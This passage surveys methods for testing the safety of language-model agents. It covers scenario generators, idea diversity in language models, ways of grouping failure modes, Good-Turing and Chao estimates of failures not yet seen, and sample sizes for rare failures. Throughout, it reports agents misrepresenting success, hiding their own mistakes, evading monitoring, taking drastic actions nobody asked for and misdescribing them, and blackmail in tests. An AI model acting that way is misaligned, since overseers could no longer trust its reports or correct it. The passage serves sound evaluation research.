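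A safety team could compare agents in the same way, scoring honesty instead of goals. In Guo and colleagues' tests with a broken file reader, Kimi-k2 would have a regret of 70 percentage points against GPT-4.1, which would be hard to miss. But GPT-4.1 also failed to mention the problem in more than a quarter of cases, and its regret would be zero because it did best. Comparing agents only with each other can't reveal a fault that they all share to the same degree.

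The search can also compare the agent with itself. It would run the agent in an office, make a small edit to the office, run the agent again, and keep the edits that make its reports less honest. If the agent admits every mistake when the log is running but only 95% without it, the gap is five percentage points, regardless of how other models behave. The search could find this gap even if nobody suspected that the log mattered, provided that its edits can remove the log, mistakes occur in both versions of the office, and the judge checks the reports against the record.

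## How test environments for language-model agents are generated

Testers need a simulated office, with files, tools and colleagues, before they can search for edits to it that make an agent less honest. Language models now write most such environments, but a person supplies the starting point, such as a list of risks, a line of work or the name of a behavior. That starting point strongly influences which kinds of misbehavior the tests can find.

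### What each generator starts from

Jia and colleagues generate scenarios for each of their sixteen kinds of risk, which include misreading the user's intent, drifting from the original goal and ignoring an order to stop. Each kind has a specification that describes how the agent might fail, what it may and may not do, which tools it gets, how the simulated user applies pressure, and how the judge should recognize the failure. GPT-5.4 receives this specification with the seven seed scenarios and writes 100 candidates. A second model and a set of rules score the candidates and keep 60, with limits on how many may share a domain, theme or type of tool. Adding the seven seeds gives 67 scenarios for each kind of risk.

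Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoControl Arena*, also start from descriptions of risks. They use seven categories:

- seizing resources or resisting shutdown as a means to some other goal
- exploiting loopholes in a task
- helping with dangerous projects such as chemical weapons
- strategic misbehavior, such as complying selectively
- evading oversight
- secretly reporting wrongdoing
- recognizing tests

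One language model turns a description into a design, and another writes the program. The 70 scenarios include classic cases from earlier research and new ones in fields such as healthcare and military defense.

In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from 50 domains of work, such as banking, retail and public health, which they drew from an occupational database and earlier agent tests. They also collected 589,742 tools, connectors and packaged skills. For each scenario, a language model took a short description of a job, picked compatible tools, and planned a workflow in which every step had the inputs it needed. This produced 10,513 scenarios that need a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 2 in AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark.

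Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, needs only a *seed instruction*, a short text that describes a situation to explore. A language model called the auditor then invents the details and talks to the agent. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seed instructions.

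Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), now integrated with Petri, starts from a description of a single behavior. A language model analyzes the description, writes scenarios meant to bring out the behavior, and runs them with the agent. A judge then scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared.

### Working out what happens next

A test environment has to determine the effects of an agent's actions, such as deleting a file. In Bloom and the standard form of Petri, a language model plays the user and also generates the tools' output during the episode. This is flexible, but later output may show the deleted file as still there.

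Li and colleagues divide the work. Ordinary code keeps track of the facts, and a language model writes what the people in the environment say:

new facts = code(old facts, agent's action)

new messages ~ language model(old messages, new facts, agent's action)

The ~ sign means the messages are drawn at random from what the model might write. Suppose the office agent accidentally overwrites a spreadsheet. The code replaces the file for the rest of the episode. A colleague's next message may be friendly or impatient, but it can't restore the old figures.

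Besides consistency, this design has an advantage for finding rare failures. If mistakes have lasting effects, the agent can get into trouble that no designer planned, including trouble it might try to hide, whereas a scenario that scripts every mishap includes only those somebody thought of.

Li and colleagues also require neutral names for tools, such as "query_db" instead of "steal_data". Jia and colleagues are less strict, and in one of their hospital scenarios the tool for making a decision without a clinician's approval is called "generated_risky_decision_tool". GPT-4o-mini used it anyway, but if an agent avoids a tool with that name, that is only weak evidence that it behaves safely.

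The conditions inside a scenario can matter as much as its subject. Li and colleagues ran their scenarios at low and high levels of *stress*, such as a tight deadline or an order from a superior, and *temptation*, such as an unsafe shortcut that saves steps. Across nine models, the share of episodes with risky actions or reasoning rose from 21.7% when both were low to 54.5% when both were high. The conference abstract of *AutoControl Arena* gives 21.4% and 52.9%. The average for risky actions alone in the project's results table is also 52.9%, so the abstract may leave out episodes where only the reasoning was risky.

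Chen and colleagues found that altering the environment exposed more failures than altering only the agent's instructions. The gap grew from 2 or 3 percentage points in the simplest scenarios to more than 17 in the most complex.

These results suggest that testing only short, calm tasks would miss a lot of misbehavior. But the designers chose stress and temptation because they already suspected both matter.

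### What the checks establish

All five projects checked their tests in some way and, as a separate kind of evidence, described the range of their tests with a count or a list.

| Generator | Evidence that the tests work | What its designers count |
|---|---|---|
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | 95.9% of human reviews passed the scenario | 16 kinds of risk, 1,072 scenarios |
| AutoControl Arena | 69 of 70 environments ran | 7 kinds of risk, 70 scenarios |
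| OpenART | 99.3% of sampled evaluators were correct | 50 domains, 10,513 scenarios |
| Petri | People read the episodes and revised the seeds | 181 seed instructions in version 2.0 |
| Bloom | Scores separated 9 of 10 altered models from the originals | One chosen behavior at a time |

Jia and colleagues had two people review 160 of the 960 machine-written scenarios. A scenario passed a review if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria: fit with its risk category, realism and tool design. To check the judge, people separately labeled 160 episodes as safe or unsafe. Individual reviewers agreed with the judge 78.1% of the time and with each other 80.0%, so the judge did about as well as another person would have. But the judge can't measure a failure that occurs once in 2,000 episodes when reviewers disagree with it on about one episode in five.

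The choice of judge also affects which risks look serious. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, resisting correction and leaving an unclear audit trail were among the less common failures. When Llama 4 Maverick judged the same agents, the rate for both was about 85%, higher than for any other category.

Li and colleagues' environments average 434 lines of code and 8.6 tools, and needed an average of 2.8 rounds of correction before they worked. The generator also reproduced ten kinds of misbehavior known from earlier reports, including blackmail. This is more informative than running without errors, because it shows that the generator can build the conditions for a known failure mode when somebody describes it. The categories are small, though. GPT-5-mini had no failures in the category for dangerous projects, but judging by the other models' percentages, that category has only about ten scenarios.

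Chen and colleagues test the evaluator, the program that acts as judge in each scenario, on two outcomes with known answers:

evaluator(safe outcome) = 0

evaluator(unsafe outcome) = 1

If either answer is wrong, the scenario goes back for repair. Other projects could copy this check, because a broken evaluator that always returns 0 would make every agent look safe. Even if 99.3% of the 10,513 evaluators work, about 70 would be faulty. The check also covers only the kind of failure the evaluator was built to detect, here mainly a leak of protected information.

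Bloom's check used ten models with secret instructions to behave oddly, for example by forming emotional bonds with users. Bloom gave nine of them clearly higher scores than the same model without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. The result also depended on which model ran the scenarios. When the odd behavior was becoming increasingly peppy, the altered and ordinary models scored about six points apart with most models running the scenarios, but only one point apart with GPT-5. Failing to find a behavior can therefore mean that the model running the test was bad at bringing it out.

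None of these checks measures coverage. The only evidence of coverage is the numbers in the right-hand column of the table, which can be misleading. Chen and colleagues print five job descriptions to illustrate the diversity of their scenarios. In workplace productivity, a project lead combines records from several systems, marks the items that conflict and prepares a report. In banking, an analyst reconciles records from several systems, ranks the anomalies and adds questions about uncertain items. In "nonprofit and culture", a customer-success manager traces dependencies and blockers through several systems and writes a risk summary. These are nearly the same job at different companies, though five examples can't represent all 10,513 scenarios.

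Counts also don't measure how common a situation is in real use. Petri's average scores depend on how many of its seed instructions could bring out each behavior, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary". Doubling the number of seeds about deception could raise a model's average deception score even if the model stayed the same.

### How repetitive language models are

Language models write most of these scenarios, so the variety of the tests depends partly on the variety of the models' ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured that variety with 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models, then scored how similar the responses were by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and unrelated responses score between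 0.1 and 0.2.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are too low a baseline for similarity. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had similarity scores above 0.8. The percentage depended on the method used to identify the ideas. In one of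 Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than one would infer from the similarity scores alone.

Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. They summarize such results with the *effective number* of ideas:

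effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of idea i. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 office scenarios, and the problem is a tight deadline in 800, a missing file in 100 and conflicting instructions in 100. The effective number is about 1.9, so the suite is less varied than one split evenly between two kinds of problem. The effective number was 1.86 for the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor.

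Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People also compare time to a river, so the models may reflect human habits. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

There were also 23 rare metaphors, each appearing in fewer than seven responses. If ideas for office trouble follow the same pattern, and the one that matters appears once in 750 scenarios, a batch of 100 candidates has an 88% chance of not including it. This is only an analogy, because neither study covered test environments. A detailed specification with seven examples could also make the ideas more or less varied.

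### Attempts to get more variety

One remedy is to change how the model picks its words. Jiang and colleagues tried *min-p sampling*, which adjusts the range of words the model may pick based on how confident it is. Extreme repetition fell, but 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7. The 61.2% above 0.8 comes from this experiment. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may be a poor remedy, since its inventors' own human ratings show no gain in diversity. They therefore consider its failure weak evidence about other methods.

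Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead. In the most effective version, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of spread, roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses differ, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Among responses that the labeling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the labeling model could classify fewer of the responses to the reworded request.

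A developer who tells the model generating test scenarios to be more original could therefore report that measured diversity has nearly tripled, even though the scenarios contain hardly any new ideas.

Using several models to write scenarios may help less than expected, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models are quite similar. It can still change what the scenarios emphasize. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write politically charged questions, Grok 4 leaned toward one party more than the other models did, and GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions.

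Bloom also has a diversity setting. At 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios consists of ten separate ideas and four variations on each. A language model rated the finished suites as more diverse when the setting was higher. But testers can't tell from those ratings whether 50 separate scenarios contain 50 different triggers or the same few in new surroundings.

Asking a model for a list may produce more variety than repeating a request for a single item, though Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this. Of the 37 metaphors in their collection, 26 appeared only in responses that listed several. A developer could ask for 20 different ways an office task might go wrong and then write a scenario for each, instead of asking for one scenario 20 times. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, so this may work better with some models than with others.

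Material from outside the model can also keep it from repeating the same patterns. Chen and colleagues use a stock of tools to bring in software that a model might never have included on its own. Judging by the sample jobs, though, new tools don't necessarily lead to new kinds of situations.

### Where an unlisted failure could get in

A new failure mode stays unknown unless some scenario triggers it and a judge or a person notices it. The example of the invented office agent shows how each generator would perform.

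Hiding one's own mistakes is not among Jia and colleagues' sixteen categories. The closest is the unclear audit trail, which concerns whether outsiders can reconstruct what went wrong. The language model might still write a scenario that tests for hiding mistakes by accident while working on another category, but that scenario would be less likely to survive review. Reviewers mark a scenario down if it doesn't fit its category, and mismatched labels were among their most frequent complaints.

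The judge also limits coverage. It marks an episode unsafe if the agent shows the behavior that the scenario was written to test, and safe otherwise. If the agent in the permit office correctly left the permit open but falsely told the user that it had called the supervisor, the judge would mark the episode safe. Jia and colleagues later studied 170 episodes closely to learn what caused the failures, but the judge had already marked all 170 unsafe.

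OpenART's long workflows give an agent many chances to make mistakes of its own. In the unaltered scenarios, agents failed to complete the task about one time in eight. Guo and colleagues found that agents are prone to claim success when they have failed, so these episodes may well contain false reports. But an evaluator that looks for leaks treats an honest report of failure and a false claim of success the same way. Chen and colleagues could look for false reports in the records they already have.

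AutoControl Arena has a less restrictive judge, which looks for rule violations in the agent's actions and deceptive planning in its reasoning, whatever the scenario is about. If the office agent overwrote a file by accident and wrote in its reasoning that nobody would notice, this judge could catch it even in a scenario about something else. It would have more trouble catching an agent that left the mistake out of its report without mentioning it in its reasoning.

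Petri is the most open-ended of the five, because the auditor can follow up on anything odd the agent does, and the judge scores every episode for many traits regardless of the seed instruction. People also read the results, which can reveal connections between behaviors that the scores don't show. For example, when Anthropic's researchers looked into why Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, they found that it often took drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned.

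People still write Petri's seed instructions and choose which to keep. Anthropic advises them to brainstorm widely, including behaviors that only future models might show. It also advises testing drafts on older models that misbehave readily, to see whether the drafts can bring out the behavior. This is a sensible way to find broken drafts, but a seed that would bring out the behavior only in a more capable model could look broken too.

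Improving a seed can also stop it from testing the intended behavior. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, opportunities for misbehavior appeared later and among more routine material, and some models never noticed them. Scores for taking drastic action without being asked fell for several models, probably at least partly because they missed the opportunities rather than because they behaved better.

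Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, a recent add-on, reduces the dependence on designers in another way. It runs the agent inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with that product's own instructions and tools. Its main purpose is realism, and Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that materials from real deployments made audits harder to tell from real use. Real software also introduces conditions that no seed writer chose. For example, if a real office product keeps no log for the manager, the test won't have one either, even if nobody has thought about logs.

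Bloom has the least scope to find unexpected behaviors, because it can't start until someone names a behavior to test. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how common it is.

Any of these projects could improve its chances of noticing something new by giving a sample of its "safe" episodes to a reader who doesn't know what the scenario was meant to test. That reader would compare the agent's report with the record and write down anything that looks wrong. This is slow, and it can't help if the scenarios never trigger the failure, but nobody needs to have listed the failure in advance.

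## Counting distinct failure modes and estimating the unseen ones

A reader who checks the "safe" office episodes might find three false reports. In one, the agent overwrote a spreadsheet, and in another it emailed the wrong client, but both times it reported that everything had gone well. In the third, the banking tool returned a false confirmation, and the agent reported that a payment had gone through. Testers could count these as three failure modes, as two (hiding a mistake and trusting a faulty tool), or as one (false reporting). They have to decide how to group such failures before they can count the failure modes a suite has exposed or estimate how many it has missed.

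### When two failures are the same

The method that takes the least work is to compare wording, by grouping failures whose texts have similar numerical summaries. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeLLM* that using summaries of the prompt alone groups failures by topic and mixes different errors within a topic. This would put the overwritten spreadsheet with other spreadsheet tasks, far from the misdirected email, although the agent hid its mistake in both. Adding a description of the error to the compared text reduces this problem.

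Testers can also group failures by mechanism. In Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent, a language model records four things about each failure: what the agent did or left out, at what point in the task, under what condition, and what would have corrected it. The program then groups failures with similar records, using a language model to decide some borderline pairs. The 536 resulting descriptions cover an average of only 2.3 failures each, and some are very narrow. One covers only agents that keep researching until the run ends without creating a required JSON file. A coarser grouping might combine this with failures to deliver other types of file. ProbeAgent has a setting for how much more alike the members of a group must be than outsiders. Raising it can split a broad group, so the number of descriptions partly reflects a choice. People accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures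 and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones, so the descriptions mostly fit, but other groupings could fit as well.

Trained people disagree about mechanisms too. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators picked a primary category for each failure from a list of four. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that language models do worse when they work alone, especially on fine-grained labels. A sensible precaution, described in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), is to accept a set of categories only if independent annotators apply it consistently to new records. This doesn't settle how many categories there should be, because annotators could apply 10 or 40 equally consistently.

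Software testers have a more objective method, which counts two failures as the same if one repair fixes both. They developed it for *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) applies the method to 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a small program. The researchers built 812 versions of that program from its development history and checked which change stopped each input from crashing it. Nine bugs accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs. A common shortcut, which compares the parts of the code that ran, would have counted 57,044 bugs. Another, which compares the last few function calls before the crash, would have counted 595. It would also have missed some real bugs, because about 16% of the call patterns matched more than one bug.

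*PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs crashes automatically, treats a new crash as a duplicate if an existing repair already prevents it. This only works if each repair is narrow, and the paper warns about a "superman patch" that fixes several problems at once. Similarly, an office agent that must get the manager's approval for every action would make far fewer mistakes of any kind, even if those mistakes had different causes.

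### How SafeAudit applies the same-remedy test

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, a different team from OpenART's, use this idea to look for gaps in agent benchmarks. Their method, SafeAudit, replaces the software repair with a safety rule in the agent's instructions. If the rules that prevent a benchmark's failures also prevent a new failure, SafeAudit treats the new failure as covered. The procedure has five steps:

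1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule that should prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. A program picks the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the rule that makes the most of the remaining cases safe, and so on. A person removes duplicates. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
3. Another language model lists 25 ways in which a series of tool calls could go wrong and writes 20 test cases for each, 500 in all.
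4. The agent attempts the cases with a rule in its instructions. Cases that the judge now rates safe drop out, and the rest go on to the next rule.
5. The share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe after the last rule is the *uncovered rate*.

In one example, a user asks the agent to forward a quarter's financial results to "the billing head". The contact list has two matches, an outside contractor and an employee. The agent picks the first match, the contractor, and sends confidential figures outside the company.

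Chen and colleagues took four environments from each of three benchmarks, where an environment is a set of tools, such as an email account, that many tasks share. They compared SafeAudit with two other ways of generating 500 cases: prompting a language model directly for failure modes, and starting from a fixed list of risk categories. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of 36 comparisons across three agents. The difference was especially large for GPT-4o-mini in a health environment, where SafeAudit's rate was 69.6% and the others' were 20.2% and 21.8%.

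They also tested five stronger models in five environments from one of the benchmarks.

| Agent | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8% | 46.4% |

These results are good evidence that an agent can have rules for every failure in a benchmark and still behave unsafely in the same environment. They don't show how many kinds of failure the benchmark missed.

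### What the uncovered rate measures

The uncovered rate counts cases, so it rises as much from many variants of one failure as from many different failures. With GPT-4o-mini, 282 of the 500 email cases (56.4%) stayed unsafe. Each pattern has 20 cases, so as few as 15 patterns could account for all 282, and several of those patterns could share the same fault, such as picking the first matching contact.

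The rate also depends on how well the agent follows rules, because an agent can ignore an instruction, whereas a software repair runs every time. The benchmark has the same gaps whichever agent takes it, so the difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B must come largely from the agents. Chen and colleagues credit GPT-5's low rate partly to its ability to apply the rules to new cases. A low rate can also reflect incompetence. In the email environment, Llama 3.1 8B had an uncovered rate of 27.8%, half of GPT-4o-mini's, but it completed only 72% of ordinary email tasks, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini, so it may have failed to finish some of the harmful actions.

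SafeAudit's method could distinguish between these explanations. Testers would write rules from the 282 leftover cases and find the smallest set that makes them safe. If six narrow rules are enough, the benchmark missed about six failure modes. If the agent still fails a case with a rule written for it, the problem is more likely that the agent isn't following rules.

Some of SafeAudit's advantage may also come from an instruction telling its generator to discard patterns that simple rules would block, since the prompt for direct generation had no such instruction. The main judge was 91.5% accurate in earlier tests, and if it consistently mistakes certain safe actions for unsafe ones, those errors could account for much of GPT-5's rate.

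Chen and colleagues do check whether the leftover cases are new, by giving each one three labels:

- *Mechanism* is how the fault arose: ambiguity, outdated information, missing information or a missing action, use of the wrong detail, or too much trust in outside information.
- *Position* is where it arose: while finding information, transferring it into an action, choosing or carrying out the action, or checking the result.
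- *Scenario* is a free label for the kind of detail that separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a contact's role.

A case is novel if no benchmark case has the same mechanism and position. If one does, the case is still novel if a language model classifies its scenario label as new. In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's leftover cases were novel.

This test can count a change in subject matter as a new failure. If the two billing contacts differed by country instead of role, the case could count as novel, even though the agent made the same mistake of choosing without asking. The test can also miss a new failure. Hiding an overwritten spreadsheet doesn't clearly match any of the five mechanisms, but the labeling model has to pick one. It might pick a missing action during checking, which would group the case with those where the agent merely forgot to check.

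Chen and colleagues also measured the uncovered rate for the first 10, 20 and up to 100 cases in two environments. It rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as broader coverage with diminishing returns. But the uncovered rate is a share of the cases tried, and a share normally stabilizes as the sample grows, even if every new case exposes a different failure mode. A *discovery curve*, which plots the total number of distinct failure modes found against the number of episodes, would be more informative because it flattens only when new modes become rare.

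### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists have the same problem when they sample animals in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the counts of rarely seen species to study the unseen part of an animal population. Efron and Thisted later treated the words in Shakespeare's works as species, to study the words he knew but never used.

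The statistician I. J. Good published the simplest estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. For agent tests, it is:

chance that the next episode shows a new failure mode ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of failure modes seen in exactly one episode, and n is the total number of episodes, including those without failures. The modes seen only once are the best guide to modes just rare enough to have been missed. If every known mode has appeared many times, an unknown mode of similar frequency would probably have appeared by now.

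Anne Chao's estimator gives a minimum for the total number of modes:

total ≥ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

S is the number of modes found so far, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

Suppose we run 1,000 episodes and see 12 failure modes. Five appeared once, three twice, and four more often. The chance that the next episode shows a new mode is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 12 + 0.999 × 25/6, or at least about 16 modes, including four or more that nobody has seen.

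The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare modes are equally common. If each appears λ times on average, the numbers of modes that appear zero, one and two times are in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Three modes appeared twice and five appeared once, so λ/2 = 3/5 and λ = 1.2. The number that never appeared is then 5/1.2, or about 4.2. In practice some modes are much rarer than others, and more of those go unseen, so the result is a minimum.

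Chao's estimate of the number of unseen failure modes can be far too low. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) work through an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once and two twice. They assume that 21 more meanings exist, each with a 1% chance of appearing. The Good-Turing formula puts the chance that the next answer has a new meaning at 20%, close to the true 21%, but Chao's formula estimates only 2.25 unseen meanings. A safety team could likewise have a good idea of how often new failure modes will turn up and still greatly underestimate how many there are.

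Even the 0.5% is only a best guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee on the error that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

The guarantee fails with probability at most γ. With 1,000 episodes and γ = 5%, it limits the error to 16 percentage points. The actual error is likely to be much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about 257,000 episodes.

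### How one decision changes the estimates

The two estimates depend on the rarest failures, so a single decision about whether two failures are the same can change both estimates substantially. In the example with 12 modes, testers might decide that two of the modes seen once are the same, or that a mode seen twice is two separate modes.

| Decision | Modes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new mode | Estimated minimum |
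|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0.5% | 16 |
| Merge two modes seen once | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.3% | 12 |
| Split one mode seen twice | 13 | 7 | 2 | 0.7% | 25 |

All three rows use the same episodes, but the estimated minimum more than doubles from the second row to the third. Because trained annotators often disagree, testers should repeat the calculation with a coarser and a finer grouping and report both results.

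Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in real data from wearable motion sensors. They started with 14 activities, such as walking, and split them into 78 categories by the sensor's angle and the intensity of the movement. The estimated share of use in categories with too little data rose with each split, even though the amount of data hadn't shrunk. With still finer categories, about 95% of use fell into categories with fewer than five examples.

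Near-copies cause the opposite problem. Both formulas assume that episodes are independent draws, but many agent tests are variants of the same scenario. Suppose the 1,000 episodes are 50 scenarios with 20 variants each, and a scenario that triggers a failure does so in most of its variants. Hardly any failure mode will then appear exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one will be close to zero, however many remain. Testers can avoid this by counting scenarios instead of episodes. If five modes each appeared in only one of the 50 scenarios, the chance that the next scenario reveals a new mode is about 5/50, or 10%.

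### Estimates that hold for one generator

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these formulas to fuzzing by treating each route through a program's code as a species. In one test, a fuzzer ran on an image-reading program for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 routes, of which 447 had been used once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would find a new route was about 7 in a million, and Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,370 routes.

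After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The estimate at 12 hours, which was supposed to be a minimum, had been almost 1,000 too high. Chao's formula gives a minimum only on average, and it assumes independent draws. This fuzzer violates that assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier inputs that produced interesting results.

That kind of search can also progress suddenly. Ten minutes into the test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Another formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. A tester who stopped at ten minutes because the curve looked flat would have missed at least another 12.8% of the statements.

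The fuzzer never crashed the image-reading program. But a crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimated chance of finding a new species was an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. Agent testers who find no failures could likewise count distinct behaviors. If 30 behaviors appeared only once in 1,000 episodes without a failure, the chance that the next episode shows a new behavior is about 3%, and the chance of a new failure should be no higher. This works only if the testers' records distinguish the failure from ordinary behavior, which a bare list of actions may not do.

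Böhme notes that these statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For agents, the 0.5% is the chance that the same generator's next episode will show a new failure mode, and the minimum of 16 includes only modes that this generator can bring out. The original office generator, with its permanent log, cannot bring out the hiding of mistakes, so the estimated chance of a new mode could fall to zero while the agent still had that fault.

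*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies Good and Turing's formula to problems that people encounter while trying out software before its release. If those people resemble later users, the result estimates how many users will meet an unknown defect. We can't get this estimate from a fuzzer's results. The data must record every encounter, since a list with one entry per defect would make all of them look equally rare. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it was at or above the true value in 53% of samples.

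When a discovery curve flattens, testers can try a different generator. If new failure modes appear quickly, the plateau came from the first generator's limits. Even repeated runs of similar tools can find different bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, every run found the same three bugs, but none found all nine.

The overlap between two generators also gives a rough estimate of the total number of failure modes. Suppose the first exposes 12 modes and the second exposes 10, with 8 in common. The first has found 8 of the second's 10 modes, so if the two search independently, it has found about 80% of all modes, and the total is about 12/0.8, or 15. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. But two generators built on language models are unlikely to be independent, because the models tend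 to produce similar scenarios. The overlap will then be too large and the estimated total too low.

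## How many generated tests a rare failure requires

A generator that can bring out a failure may still not do so in the episodes testers run. The invented office agent conceals a mistake in 1 of 2,000 real tasks. If testers ran 2,000 tasks exactly like the real ones, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no concealment.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

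(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If n episodes produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the rate were higher than about 3/n, n episodes would pass without a failure less than one time in 20, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

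By this rule, n clean episodes put the failure rate below 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean episodes, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A product that handles a million tasks a day would fail about once a day at a rate of one in a million, and ruling that out takes three million clean episodes. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers who dismiss one failure as a glitch understate the limit by over a third.

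Some serious misbehavior is common enough to appear in much smaller samples. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in a similar share. At a 2% rate, 150 independent sessions give a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

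### What 50,000 similar episodes are worth

The rule of three assumes independent episodes, but variants of the same seed scenario tend to turn out alike. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 1 if all variants of a scenario have the same outcome and 0 if they are no more alike than variants of different scenarios. With m variants per scenario and n episodes in total,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

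The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures. If the outcome of one episode has variance σ², the total for m independent episodes has variance mσ². A correlation of ρ between outcomes adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of variants, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a developer runs 1,000 variants of each of 50 seed scenarios, with no failures in the 50,000 episodes. The divisor is 500.5, so the episodes are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.006% to about 3%.

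For example, suppose each seed scenario either triggers the failure in half of its variants or never triggers it, which makes the correlation close to 0.5. If no test fails, then none of the 50 scenarios is a trigger. By the rule of three, triggers make up less than about 6% of such scenarios, and because each trigger produces the failure half the time, the overall failure rate is below about 3%. Other patterns with the same correlation can give a lower limit, so the formula is only a rough guide.

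Adding more variants of the same scenarios barely helps. Ten variants of each scenario, 500 episodes in all, give about as much information as 91 independent episodes. The next 49,500 episodes add the equivalent of only nine more, whereas 50 new scenarios would double the total.

A clean result also gives no information about ρ, because every episode has the same outcome. Testers could estimate ρ from a more common failure, such as not finishing the task, and hope that the rare failure behaves similarly. The cautious choice is again to count scenarios, which assumes that ρ is 1. Jia and colleagues' 1,072 scenarios came from 112 seeds. A clean run would put the failure rate below 0.3% if all the scenarios were independent, but only below 2.7% if each seed and its variants counted as one.

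### Reading the Gray Swan scores
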